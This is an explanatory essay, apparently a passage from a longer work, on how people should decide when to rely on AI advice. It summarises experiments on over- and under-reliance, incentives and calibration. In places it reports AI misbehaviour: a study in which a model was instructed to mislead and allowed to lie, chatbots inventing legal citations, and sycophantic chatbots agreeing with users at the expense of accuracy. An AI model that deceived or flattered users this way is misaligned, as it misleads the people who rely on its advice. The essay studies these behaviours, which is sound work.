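A doctor's private threshold for following AI advice may be too low for one recommendation and too high for another. If an AI system recommends sending a patient home, following the advice saves the doctor time, but the patient bears most of the harm if it is wrong. If the system recommends another scan, following the advice may protect the doctor from blame for a missed illness, while the patient bears the radiation and somebody else pays the bill. If it recommends skipping a routine scan, the doctor may reject good advice because she would take the blame for the rare mistake.

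Community health workers in rural India seem to feel pressure both to rely on AI and to be wary of it. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* cites research in which health workers valued AI because it lent legitimacy to their advice to patients, a benefit they receive even when the advice is wrong. It also cites research that found diagnostic apps could be a burden because workers worried about errors and being held accountable. The patient may suffer far more than the worker, for instance if a chatbot's mistake leads to a missed referral for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

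In the same study, 61 of these workers saw four versions of a chatbot with identical health content. They preferred the version that used stories about other health workers, but often trusted it when it was wrong. They liked the version in the health department's official voice least, but its bureaucratic tone led them to pause and cross-check. Both effects were stronger when official guidance clashed with local conditions. The study used scenarios, so it didn't measure what happened to patients, but its results suggest that letting workers choose the chatbot they like best would be a mistake.

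A consultant on a fixed fee is in much the same position as the lawyer, but may have no opponent looking for errors. Clients often hire consultants because they can't answer the question themselves, which also makes it hard to notice a wrong answer. The consultant may therefore expect to bear an even smaller share of the loss.

### When thinking is not worth the effort

Professionals also save effort by accepting an AI's answer. Under the rule in *When Thinking Pays Off*, a person does best to accept an AI's answer even if the AI is less accurate than she is, as long as the gap is at most λ/(γ + β). Here λ is the effort of working out the answer, γ is the reward for a right answer, and β is the penalty for a wrong one.

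Suppose someone is right 90% of the time, working out an answer herself takes effort worth 20, and a right answer is worth 1,000 more than a wrong one to everyone together. If she bore all of that difference, she should accept an AI up to 2 percentage points less accurate than herself. If her own pay changes by only 100, she will accept one up to 20 points less accurate. She would then defer to an AI that is right 71% of the time, which saves her effort worth 20 but reduces the answer's value to everyone together by 190 on average.

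Incentives are misaligned when one person saves effort by deferring to the AI and someone else bears the consequences of its errors. The paper goes too far in treating all deference that saves effort as misaligned, because some people, like the man with the tax form, bear all the consequences themselves.

One remedy is to pay a person a bonus θ for each right answer she works out herself. Setting θ = λ/P(she is right) cancels her incentive to defer. If the effort is worth λ = 20 and she is right 80% of the time, the bonus should be 25, so that she receives 20 on average for each answer she works out.

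The researchers tested bonuses on 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs with help from an AI. One group earned 6 pence for every right answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they chose to solve the image themselves. A third earned 3 pence, plus 6 more if they solved the image themselves when the AI's confidence was low.

| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus only where AI confidence was low |
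|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepted the AI's answer without solving** | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| **Right answers, all images** | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| **Right answers where people usually beat the AI** | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| **Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer** | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| **Average number of images finished** | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced reliance, but people who could earn a bonus on every image often claimed to solve the image themselves but entered the AI's answer. Some may have solved it and agreed with the AI, but others wrote that they had done it for the money. The targeted bonus helped most where people were usually better than the AI.

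The evidence that the targeted bonus improved decisions is weaker than the evidence that it reduced reliance on the AI. The paper reports a statistically significant overall gain in accuracy, but the gain was one percentage point, less than a tenth of a standard deviation, which is too small to establish with groups of 60 people. People with the targeted bonus also worked more slowly. Multiplying the average number of answers by the average accuracy gives roughly 15.4 right answers per person, against 16.3 without a bonus. An employer would have to decide whether slightly higher accuracy was worth getting fewer answers. Wrong answers harmed nobody outside the experiment, so it tested how pay affects effort, not whether people take more care when others would be harmed.

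### The moral crumple zone

Making a decision-maker bear more of the consequences of mistakes helps only if she has some control over them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Mukherjee and Chang (2025), in *Agentic AI*, summarise her argument with the example of a self-driving car. After an accident, people may deflect blame from the manufacturer by blaming the human at the scene, who had no real authority over the car's automated behaviour.

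A lawyer who files court decisions invented by a chatbot usually doesn't fit this description, because she chooses to use the chatbot, can look the decisions up, and signs the brief. A nurse whose hospital requires her to approve a hundred AI recommendations an hour fits it much better, because she cannot check them all and will lose her job if she rejects them all. Blaming her for all of L may make her anxious without preventing any errors, since the hospital controls the number of cases and the choice of system. It would be better to put the loss on the hospital, which can buy a more accurate system or give her more time.

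Some legal cases are closer to the nurse's situation. *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* (Keckley, 2026) reports that a Delaware magistrate judge found three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief that cited invented authorities. The local lawyer had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors, and the judge imposed $3,000 sanctions only on the other two. That seems right if he had much less chance to find the errors, although sparing everyone who signs at the last minute would encourage lawyers to send their briefs late.

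### Taking a risk for someone who has not agreed to it

Even advice that passes the total threshold may be unfair to follow. At p = 0.95, the lawyer expects to gain 86 by citing without checking, and the others expect to lose 36. The total expected gain is 50, but nobody asked the others whether they would accept a loss to save her time. If the whole 36 fell on her client, she could explain the risk and reduce her fee by 40. Both would then expect to gain, and the client could refuse. Without such an offer, the positive total means only that she could have compensated the client, who still expects to lose 36.

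Professionals may sometimes be justified in following AI advice even when the person at risk has not agreed, because refusing good advice also imposes a loss on that person. Suppose an AI gives a doctor a recommendation for an unconscious patient that is 95% likely to be right. If the doctor follows it, the patient gains 100 if it is right and loses 900 if it is wrong. Refusing it leaves the patient worse off by 50 on average. The patient has not agreed to that loss either, and the doctor has to choose between the two risks.

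Some people think causing harm is worse than failing to provide a benefit. The doctor could allow for this by counting the loss from wrong advice twice, which raises the threshold to 1,800/1,900, or about 0.947. The recommendation still narrowly passes. An absolute ban on causing harm without consent would rule out much of emergency medicine, and a doctor has a duty to help her patients as well as to avoid injuring them. If the patient is awake, the doctor should ask them, partly because they may value the gain and the loss differently than she does.

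The lawyer can't defend herself in the same way, because most of the gain from skipping the check is hers. She also can't easily get the judge and the other side to consent. Court rules partly take the place of their consent. In American federal courts, Rule 11 requires lawyers to certify, after reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports what they file. With p = 0.95, looking the decision up would reduce the lawyer's own expected gain by 11 and spare the others an expected loss of 36, so she should look it up even if no court would ever catch her.

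## Do people adjust their reliance to accuracy and to stakes?

Someone who used the reliance threshold would follow a more accurate adviser more often, and would demand more certainty when following wrong advice would harm her much more than missing right advice. Recent experiments with AI advisers provide fairly clear evidence on whether people respond to accuracy, conflicting evidence on whether higher stakes make them more careful, and almost none on whether they respond to the ratio of L to B.

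### Learning whether an adviser is any good

People can learn how accurate an AI adviser is if someone tells them the right answers afterwards, but they seem to learn very little otherwise. The best evidence comes from four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Participants each answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes per question, and answered those five again.

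In the first three experiments, GPT-4.5, a model OpenAI has since retired, advised American undergraduates. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always contradicted the participants, which showed how much its record had affected them. The percentages below are the shares of participants who adopted its answer in the fifth conversation.

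| | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1: feedback, participant unsure of her answer** | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| **Experiment 2: no feedback, participant unsure** | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| **Experiment 3: feedback, participant sure and right** | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| **Experiment 3: no feedback, participant sure and right** | 38% | not tested | 48% |

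Experiments 1 and 2, with 123 and 128 participants, took place at different times, so some other difference between the groups could have produced the contrast. Experiment 3 removed this doubt by assigning feedback at random. Of its 420 participants, 203 talked with the adviser and the rest saw only a one-line hint. The difference between 38% and 48% is not statistically significant, so it suggests only that people without feedback didn't tell good advisers from bad, not that they prefer bad ones.

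In Experiment 3, the adviser always argued for the wrong answer in the last conversation. When it had been right four times out of four before that, two-thirds of the participants gave up a right answer, although participants' average confidence in these answers was 95%. Judged by outcome, this is severe over-reliance, but the choice may have been reasonable. These participants had just learned of the adviser's perfect record and that two of their own most confident answers were wrong. Of all the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence, 45% were wrong. Someone who is wrong that often when confident has good reason to defer to an adviser that has made no mistakes so far, but deferring makes it harder to notice the adviser's first mistake.

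The 61% in Experiment 1 is harder to defend. When a question has two options, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because people can choose the other answer. Participants who had seen four errors in a row still usually did what the adviser recommended, even though they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7.

In Experiment 2, people without feedback estimated that the always-right adviser had made fewer errors than the always-wrong one, and in the early conversations they resisted false claims more than true ones. But this did not make them more sceptical of the adviser in the last conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

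Much of the adviser's influence came from its arguments. In Experiment 3, the one-line hint, which gave an answer without reasons, persuaded 17% of participants, while a conversation persuaded 42%. True claims were noticeably more persuasive than false ones only when participants were already confident in their own answers. Pooling data from all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that the difference was about 1 percentage point when participants were 50% confident and about 17 points when they were 90% confident. People mostly ask chatbots about things they are unsure of, where true claims have the least advantage over false ones.

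Nobody paid the participants for right answers, and an adviser told to mislead may be more persuasive than one that makes unintended mistakes. Five short conversations are also a poor substitute for months of use. Still, real-life feedback is often worse than a later look at the answers, the next-best alternative for the no-feedback groups. The woman with the medicine may learn only months later whether stopping was safe, and if her illness never returns, she won't know whether the chatbot was right or she was lucky.

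### Adjusting in the right direction, but too little

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) measured reliance by how much people would pay to use an AI tool. In the study, 577 American adults saw ten attempts by the tool to draw a diagram, and one, three or five of the attempts failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a new diagram, which would earn them $0.50 if the tool succeeded. A computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Under this procedure, people do best to bid exactly what the chance is worth to them.

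If the tool succeeds 90% of the time, a chance at 50 cents is worth 45 cents on average. The table compares the actual bids with values calculated this way.

| Failures seen | Average bid | Observed success rate × 50 cents |
|---|---|---|
| **1 in 10** | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| **3 in 10** | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| **5 in 10** | 21 cents | 25 cents |

The bids fell as errors rose, but by only 6 cents instead of the calculated 20. The low bids alone don't show under-reliance, because participants had to write the tool's instructions and may have doubted that they could do it well, and some may have disliked the gamble or the effort. But even if they expected to spoil 40% of the attempts themselves, the value of the chance should have fallen by 12 cents. People who had seen a good tool and people who had seen a poor one behaved more alike than they should have.

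Anthis and colleagues also varied whether the tool failed on simple or complicated diagrams. They expected failures on simple diagrams to discourage people more, because a tool that fails at easy things is hard to predict. Average bids were 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complicated ones, which is not a significant difference. People seem to have considered the number of errors but made little use of their pattern, which could have helped them decide which tasks to give the tool.

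### A language model or another person

Results from older studies conflict on whether people favour programs over human advisers. Anthis and colleagues cite research on algorithm aversion, in which people abandon a program after seeing it make a minor mistake they would forgive in a human adviser. They also cite research in which people prefer programs to human judgement.

In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared AI and human advisers directly. They recruited American adults online and kept data from 386 of them. Each decision-maker had either GPT-5 or another participant as an adviser, and everyone received feedback. Across all conversations, decision-makers' final answers matched GPT-5's 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. These figures include cases in which the adviser agreed with the decision-maker's first answer, so they overstate reliance in both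 groups.

The fifth conversation, in which the adviser always disagreed, is more informative. A language model that had been right four times persuaded 90% of people, and one that had been right twice persuaded 55%. The figures for human advisers were 51% and 45%, so a good record made no clear difference. But the human advisers were amateurs who had to defend whichever answer the researchers assigned, often without knowing why it might be right, and their messages were about a quarter as long as the model's. The comparison therefore doesn't show that people would follow a chatbot over a doctor.

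The study suggests that people start out relying heavily on language models. In the first conversation, before the adviser had a track record, 83% of people whom the model contradicted adopted its answer, compared with 50% of those whom a human adviser contradicted. Feedback then mainly reduced reliance on the model that made mistakes. A new user who trusts a chatbot at first therefore needs to see its errors, and she is unlikely to notice them unless someone else points them out.

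### Following too little

Over-reliance was not the main problem in *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), a study of 23 experienced trivia players competing in nine teams. Before each game, a team chose two AI agents from a pool of 16, built on older models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On "bonus" questions, the team agreed on its own answer, saw both agents' answers, explanations and stated confidence, and then gave a final answer.

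The teams were right 42.8% of the time on their own and 81.7% with the agents' help. A randomly chosen agent was right 59.4% of the time. Gor and colleagues report that teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to replace a wrong answer with an agent's right one, and dropped a right answer for an agent's wrong one 1.7% of the time. Both rates are much lower than those in Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment. Trivia players know a lot about their subject, and these teams could discuss each answer and had often watched the same agents succeed and fail in earlier rounds. When the two agents disagreed, the teams' rate of picking the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the competition.

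In about half of all cases, the team had no answer or little confidence in its answer, and it then adopted an agent's answer 96.3% of the time. This was the right policy, even though it looks like blind deference, because a wrong bonus answer carried no penalty. A team with no answer of its own therefore had L = 0 and a reliance threshold of zero.

Under-reliance rose to 64.5% when the team was wrong and one of the two agents had given the same wrong answer. Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Trusting an answer more because an agent agrees isn't always irrational, since agreement is often a sign that the answer is right. The figure also covers only cases in which the team was wrong, so the agreement was always misleading. A fairer test would include cases in which an agent confirmed a right answer.

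### An adviser that errs in one direction

An adviser's errors can also favour one recommendation. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) gave 46 people in the UK lists of patients' symptoms and asked them to decide whether each patient had a common cold, influenza or dengue, a tropical disease. The instructions described colds as the most common human disease and dengue as very rare, with only six locally acquired cases reported in Europe. Each participant judged 60 patients with advice from a model trained on equal numbers of the three diseases, and 60 with advice from a model trained mostly on dengue cases, which diagnosed dengue far too often. The researchers picked the cases so that both models were right half the time.

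When participants started out wrong and the advice was right, they switched to it 55% of the time with the balanced model but only 12% of the time with the model that favoured dengue. When they started out right and the model disagreed, they kept their answer 75% of the time with the dengue-prone model and 58% of the time with the balanced one. So they discounted advice from the model that kept making the same recommendation, even when it was right.

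But the discounted advice still influenced participants. The researchers estimate that advice from the balanced model lowered the odds of choosing dengue over a cold by about a fifth, while advice from the dengue-prone model raised them by more than half. Over the 60 cases, participants also became more likely to choose dengue before seeing any advice, so they had absorbed some of the model's bias even though they rejected most of its recommendations.

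Von Felten and colleagues interpret this drift as an interaction between the model's bias and base-rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is. The same neglect makes people overrate a positive test for a rare disease. Before receiving advice, participants chose dengue less often than a cold, so they gave the base rates some weight. But the odds were 0.63 to 1, which is high for a disease with six local cases in Europe.

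This behaviour is hard to judge because the diseases in the experiment did not occur at the stated base rates. Dengue was about as common among the balanced model's patients as the other two diseases. A participant who believed the instructions would have rejected nearly every diagnosis of dengue, and the researchers would have counted each rejection as under-reliance if the patient had the disease. The low figure of 12% may therefore partly reflect good sense about rare diseases. The drift towards dengue is more worrying, since nothing participants had been told justified it.

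### When the stakes rise

If the gain and loss from the woman's medicine were both ten times as large (B = 1,000 and L = 9,000), her reliance threshold would still be 0.9. But ringing a pharmacist who is never wrong, at k = 20, would be her best choice whenever p was between 0.02 and about 0.998, instead of between 0.2 and about 0.98. Higher stakes should therefore make people check more, which should reduce over-reliance if they have a good way to check.

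Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found that people accepted wrong AI suggestions less often when a right answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned them 1 cent. The 114 participants judged which of four exits a large maze led to, after an AI had suggested one. Half of them also saw the AI's proposed route. Each participant worked for the lower payment in one half of the experiment and the higher payment in the other.

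The sums involved make the difference easy to understand. The AI was wrong on about a quarter of the mazes. At the low rate, a person who always found the right exit herself could therefore expect to earn only a quarter of a cent more per maze than if she accepted every suggestion, and few people would trace a path through a 50-by-50-square maze for that. At the high rate, she could expect to earn 12.5 cents more.

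Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, found the opposite. He analysed data from 52 people who looked at simulated X-rays of block-shaped creatures and decided whether each creature had an invented bone disease. They judged 40 images alone and then again with advice from an AI that was right on 28 of them. For the 24 people in the low-stakes group, the disease was mild and the bonus was £1.50. For the 28 in the raised-stakes group, the disease was life-threatening, its treatment was invasive and the bonus was £4.50.

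With AI advice, the raised-stakes group spent longer on each image but was no more accurate, and it made more wrong decisions on the images that the AI got wrong. When a participant's first answer was right and the AI was wrong, the median participant kept the right answer 42% of the time with low stakes and 33% with raised stakes. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

In Johnson's study, longer deliberation went with better resistance to wrong advice when stakes were low, but seemingly not when they were raised. In the low-stakes group, the odds of resisting wrong advice were about 3.1 times as high for each standard step in time. For the raised-stakes group, that figure is multiplied by 0.32, which gives almost exactly 1, meaning no change in the odds. Johnson writes that people in this group deferred more to wrong advice the longer they deliberated, but his estimates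 show little sign of that. People may also take longer over images they find difficult, so even the benefit in the low-stakes group may not come from the extra time.

Of several possible explanations for the conflicting results, the most plausible is that people could check a maze for certain, whereas someone unsure about an X-ray could only look at it again. In another of Vasconcelos and colleagues' experiments, 15 people saw the AI's illegal moves through walls marked in blue, and none of them followed its wrong answers. If more effort doesn't bring more certainty, a person under pressure may look longer, still feel unsure and defer to the AI.

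How the researchers set the stakes may matter just as much. Vasconcelos and colleagues changed only the payment for each right answer, and each participant experienced both payments. Johnson changed the size of the bonus, the severity of the disease and the accuracy required. The smaller bonus shrank as accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, and the larger one shrank as accuracy fell from 90% to 75%. If each bonus reached zero at the bottom of its range, someone who always followed the AI would have kept two-thirds of the smaller bonus and none of the larger one. That should have discouraged people in the raised-stakes group from always following the AI. But a participant in that group who thought she was getting less than 75% right would have had no money left to gain by trying harder.

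The raised-stakes group may not have felt that more was at stake. Both groups' median rating of the task's importance was 5 out of 5. The low-stakes group may already have cared about the creatures' health as much as it could, in which case the larger bonus and harder target added pressure rather than importance.

The maze experiment is also stronger evidence because it had more than twice as many participants and compared each person with herself, which removes differences in ability between groups. Johnson's experiment found a modest difference between a group of 24 people and a group of 28, which is too little evidence to conclude that high stakes make people worse at using AI advice. Together, the two experiments better support the view that higher stakes make people try harder, and that trying harder helps when they have something useful to do with the effort. Testing this properly would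 require an experiment that varies both the stakes and how easy the advice is to check.

### Making one kind of error dearer

Neither experiment shows whether people demand more certainty when L is large compared with B. A wrong answer had the same effect on the maze payments and on Johnson's bonuses whether the participant had accepted a bad suggestion or rejected a good one. Johnson's story about the disease raised the stakes of both errors, since missing the disease could kill the patient and a false diagnosis would lead to invasive treatment.

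It would be unethical to choose at random whose mistakes lead to hospital, so experiments that vary the stakes have to use points or money in place of that harm. Researchers can still run randomised studies of medical advice from chatbots. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, February 2026) reports one such study with members of the public, using models that predate its publication.

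A simple experiment could test this by having two groups diagnose the same images with the same AI. The first group would lose nine points for treating a healthy patient and one point for missing the disease, and the second group would face the reverse. The total at stake would be the same, but the first group should follow a recommendation to treat only if it is at least 90% likely to be right, while the second should follow it if it is at least 10% likely to be right. If both groups followed recommendations to treat equally often, they would be responding to the AI's accuracy but ignoring the consequences of its mistakes.

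The trivia competition offers some indirect evidence, because right and wrong answers to its "tossup" questions had fixed but unequal consequences. An agent could answer these questions without asking its human teammates, unless they had muted it for the rest of the game. A right answer earned the team 10 points. A wrong answer barred the team from trying again, and also lost it 5 points if given before the end of the question.

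How reliable an agent had to be depended on the probability q that the humans would have answered correctly without it. Ignoring the bonus questions that a right answer unlocked, letting the agent answer gains 10 − 10q if it is right and loses 5 + 10q if it is wrong, so it is worthwhile when the agent's chance of being right exceeds (5 + 10q)/15. This threshold is one-third for a team that would never have known the answer and two-thirds for a team that would have been right half the time. The agents were right on about 71% of the questions they answered, so only strong teams had reason to mute an average agent.

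Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting agents than Gor and colleagues estimate they would have scored by leaving them on. The exception was a strong team that muted too much. Together, the other eight captured 79% of what a team with perfect foresight could have gained. In 73% of cases teams muted an agent later than a team with perfect foresight would have, and in 18% they did it too early, by almost ten questions on average. Some of the delay is unavoidable, because nobody can tell from one mistake whether an agent is bad or unlucky. These players seem to have handled unequal penalties quite well, but they were experts at the game who knew those penalties by heart and usually found out within seconds whether an agent had been right.

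## How can a user find out how far to trust an AI system?

Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine, a tax form or a contract seldom gets feedback as quickly as the trivia players did, so they have to judge its advice in some other way. Philosophers have long asked a similar question: how can a layperson decide which of two disagreeing human experts to believe if she doesn't know enough to assess what they say? *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) lists five kinds of evidence she could use.

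### Judging an expert without being one

The layperson can listen to the experts' arguments. She usually can't tell whether the premises are true, but she may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman counts this as some evidence that the first has greater expertise. He gives less weight to quick, polished answers, because well-coached witnesses can give those too.

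A user can also find out whether other experts agree and what credentials each one has. Experts' interests, such as who funds their work, are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study which found that 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies of new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence of all. A layperson can often check an expert's answers later, even if she can't judge them when they're given. For example, few people today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone who is there on the day will know.

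### Which evidence works for a chatbot

The philosopher P. D. Magnus argues in *On trusting chatbots* (2025) that most of the usual ways of judging a source fail with chatbots. Magnus points out that people who write like physicists usually know some physics, because they learned the language and the subject together. A language model learns to produce text that resembles what experts write, so it sounds just as expert when it is wrong. It can also produce a fluent reply to almost any objection, so a user learns little about whether it is right from seeing it answer every one.

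A plausible answer is only weak evidence that a chatbot is right, because the chatbot may present a guess in the same form as a fact. Users can more easily judge an answer that is clearly implausible. For example, ChatGPT once told Magnus that the "James–Rudner–Douglas thesis" was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, which anyone can reject because Popper and Lewis are not in the name.

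Testing a chatbot on topics the user already knows can also mislead. ChatGPT gave Magnus a fairly good account of inductive risk, a much-discussed topic in the philosophy of science, and then a wrong account of the thesis, which is closely related but appears in only a handful of papers. A chatbot is more likely than an ordinary source to become unreliable just where the reader's own knowledge ends, because readers and language models both tend to do worse on topics about which people have written little.

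Magnus's examples come from a 2023 version of ChatGPT, and newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind. He also argues that a chatbot can't be an authority because it has no concern for the truth. That seems right, but it doesn't settle whether to rely on a chatbot. People reasonably rely on thermometers, which have no concern for the truth either, because tests show that they are accurate. His more serious objection is that a chatbot's accuracy varies with the version, the topic and the wording of the question, so no single figure describes it. This makes a track record harder to use, but it still has some value.

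Credentials have a similar weakness. A person who passes a medical exam can usually do related things that the exam left out, but a chatbot with the same marks may not be able to. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI systems should earn trust through demonstrated competence, claims that people can test, and intellectually honest behaviour. Tests of those qualities could become a useful credential. The researchers work at Google, which sells AI systems, so Goldman's advice about interests suggests that someone other than the provider should run the tests. It also suggests giving a chatbot's recommendations less weight if the provider profits when the user follows them.

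### Keeping a record

A user can keep her own record of how often a chatbot is right. She picks questions like those she expects to ask, with answers she can later check elsewhere, such as in a medicine's leaflet or with a pharmacist or the tax office. Before checking each answer, she writes down her own answer, the chatbot's answer with any stated confidence, the date and the model's name. She starts a new conversation for each question, since earlier messages can influence later answers. She also decides beforehand which questions will count, so that memorable successes and failures don't distort the total. She needs to check the answers because the people in Jones and colleagues' experiments who never learned the right answers relied on good and bad advisers alike.

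Suppose a user checks a chatbot's answers to 30 independent questions and finds no errors. If the chatbot's true error rate is e, the chance of this result is (1 − e)³⁰. That chance is 5% when e ≈ 0.095, so the 95% upper bound on the error rate is just under 10%. If the true rate were above this bound, the user would find at least one error in 30 checks more than 95% of the time. For n checks without an error, the bound is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 error-free checks.

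The table gives the number of right answers in a row that would put the chatbot's accuracy above various reliance thresholds by this standard.

| Reliance threshold | Right answers in a row | Time at five checks a week |
|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 5 | 1 week |
| **0.9** | 29 | 6 weeks |
| **0.99** | 299 | more than a year |
| **0.999** | 2,995 | more than 11 years |

A single error raises the requirement for the 0.9 threshold from 29 answers to 46.

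The 95% standard is cautious, and a single decision requires only an average estimate of p. Someone who starts out thinking every error rate equally likely should, after 30 right answers in a row, put the chance of an error on the next question at 1 in 32. With this method, 9 right answers are enough for the estimate of p to pass 0.9, but passing 0.99 takes 99 and passing 0.999 takes 999. The result for 9 answers also depends heavily on the starting assumption. By either method, hardly anyone could show through their own testing that a chatbot meets a very high threshold.

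The record should also come from cases like the one being decided. When the woman with the medicine considers going against her doctor, she needs to know how often the chatbot is right when it contradicts a good fallback. If it contradicted her fallback on only 4 of the 30 questions and was right each time, the upper bound on its error rate in such cases is about 53%. She would learn almost nothing about this decision from thirty answers that only confirmed the leaflet. She should also count recommendations to stop a treatment separately from recommendations to see a doctor, because their errors may differ in how often they occur and how much harm they do.

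An AI system's good record on medicines is weak evidence of how well it will handle tax, or of how well its next version will perform. For example, GPT-5.1 invented a larger share of its legal citations than the best GPT-4o release did. Magnus adds that providers may change a model between announced updates, and that when a notorious mistake disappears, the provider may have fixed only that answer.

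Repeating ten old questions after an update is a sensible precaution, but it reliably catches only large changes. Ten questions would reveal at least one error about 89% of the time if accuracy had dropped to 80%, but only about 40% of the time if it had dropped to 95%. Published tests with thousands of questions can detect much smaller changes, but their questions may be tidier than the ones people ask.

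### Asking a second model

Agreement between advisers is good evidence only if they don't make the same mistakes. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Their agreement adds nothing to the guru's own word, however many of them there are. A second adviser's agreement counts only if she is more likely to agree when the first adviser is right than when he is wrong. Her agreement multiplies the odds that he is right by the ratio of those two probabilities.

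Suppose two chatbots each answer 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly. The more questions they both get wrong, the less reliable their answers are when they agree.

| | Independent errors | 60 errors in common |
|---|---|---|
| **Both right** | 810 | 860 |
| **Both wrong** | 10 | 60 |
| **They disagree** | 180 | 80 |
| **Chance that an agreed answer is right** | 98.8% | 93.5% |

With 60 errors in common, agreement multiplies the odds by only about 1.6, compared with 9 when the errors are independent.

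Real models do share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Some of this overlap probably arises because people and models alike are more likely to choose certain wrong answers. But models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even across companies. Consulting the two best chatbots is therefore a poor way to get independent opinions.

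*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports even more overlap. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the models was right on 98.4%. Weak models may explain part of the vote's poor result. A user who doesn't know which model is best might still do better with a vote than with a model picked at random.

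A second model is more useful for raising doubts about an answer than for confirming it. In the right-hand column of the table, the first chatbot is right only half the time when the two disagree, so a disagreement is a strong reason to check elsewhere. A second model is also a poor choice for marking the answers in the user's record. Kim and colleagues found that a model overestimates the accuracy of weaker models when it marks their answers, because it marks the mistakes they share with it as correct.

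### Asking the opposite question

Chatbots can also be sycophantic, meaning that they tend to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Suppose the woman writes that her pills make her tired and she would love to stop taking them, and the chatbot replies that stopping is fine. If it would have given the same reply whether or not stopping was safe, its reply is no evidence that stopping is safe, just as the agreement of the guru's followers is no evidence that the guru is right.

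She can test for this by asking again in a new conversation with the opposite slant. She gives the same medicine, dose, illness and history, but writes that she would rather carry on and that her sister is urging her to stop. If the chatbot now recommends carrying on, its recommendation depends on her apparent wishes, and she should ignore both answers. If it recommends stopping both times, she has ruled out one source of error, but it may still be wrong for another reason. Neutral wording is best for the question she means to act on, because it gives the chatbot no preference to agree with.

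### Do aids to calibration work?

Researchers have tested several ways of helping people decide when to follow an AI, including telling them how accurate it is. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) gave people transcripts of a 1950s American game show in which three contestants all claim to be the same person. Participants guessed who was telling the truth, then saw an AI's guesses and could switch to them. The AI was right in one, two or three cases out of five.

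Participants who didn't know that the worst adviser was right only 20% of the time became less accurate than they had been on their own. Telling them its accuracy prevented this. The adviser that was right 60% of the time helped whether or not people knew its accuracy, apparently because it was about as good as they expected. Disclosure therefore seems to protect people mainly from systems that are worse than they assume. But the disclosed figures described the exact five cases participants saw, and a provider's general accuracy figure would be much less informative about a particular question.

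Showing the AI's confidence in each answer can also help users. The threshold rule requires an accurate percentage, but people may not use it well. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people sometimes made better decisions when the stated confidence was too high. Participants dated paintings, recognised cities, detected sarcasm and guessed people's incomes. The advice they received was an average of earlier participants' answers rather than an AI's output. Some saw well-calibrated confidence, and others saw inflated figures, such as 80% instead of 70%.

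According to *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022), an article from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), inflating the AI's stated confidence improved people's accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points, depending on the task. People had tended to ignore advice given with 60% or 70% confidence, even when it was better than their own judgement.

This worked because the advice was more accurate than the participants and they were using it too little. On the paintings, the advice was right 90% of the time, while unaided participants were right 64% of the time. Participants also got no feedback on individual answers, so they couldn't learn to discount the exaggeration. Vodrahalli and colleagues did not test experts, and they say their method isn't ready for practical use. Inflated confidence would be dangerous for the woman with the medicine. If the chatbot's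 true chance of being right were 85% but it stated 93%, she would stop because the stated figure was above her threshold of 90%, and she would lose 50 on average.

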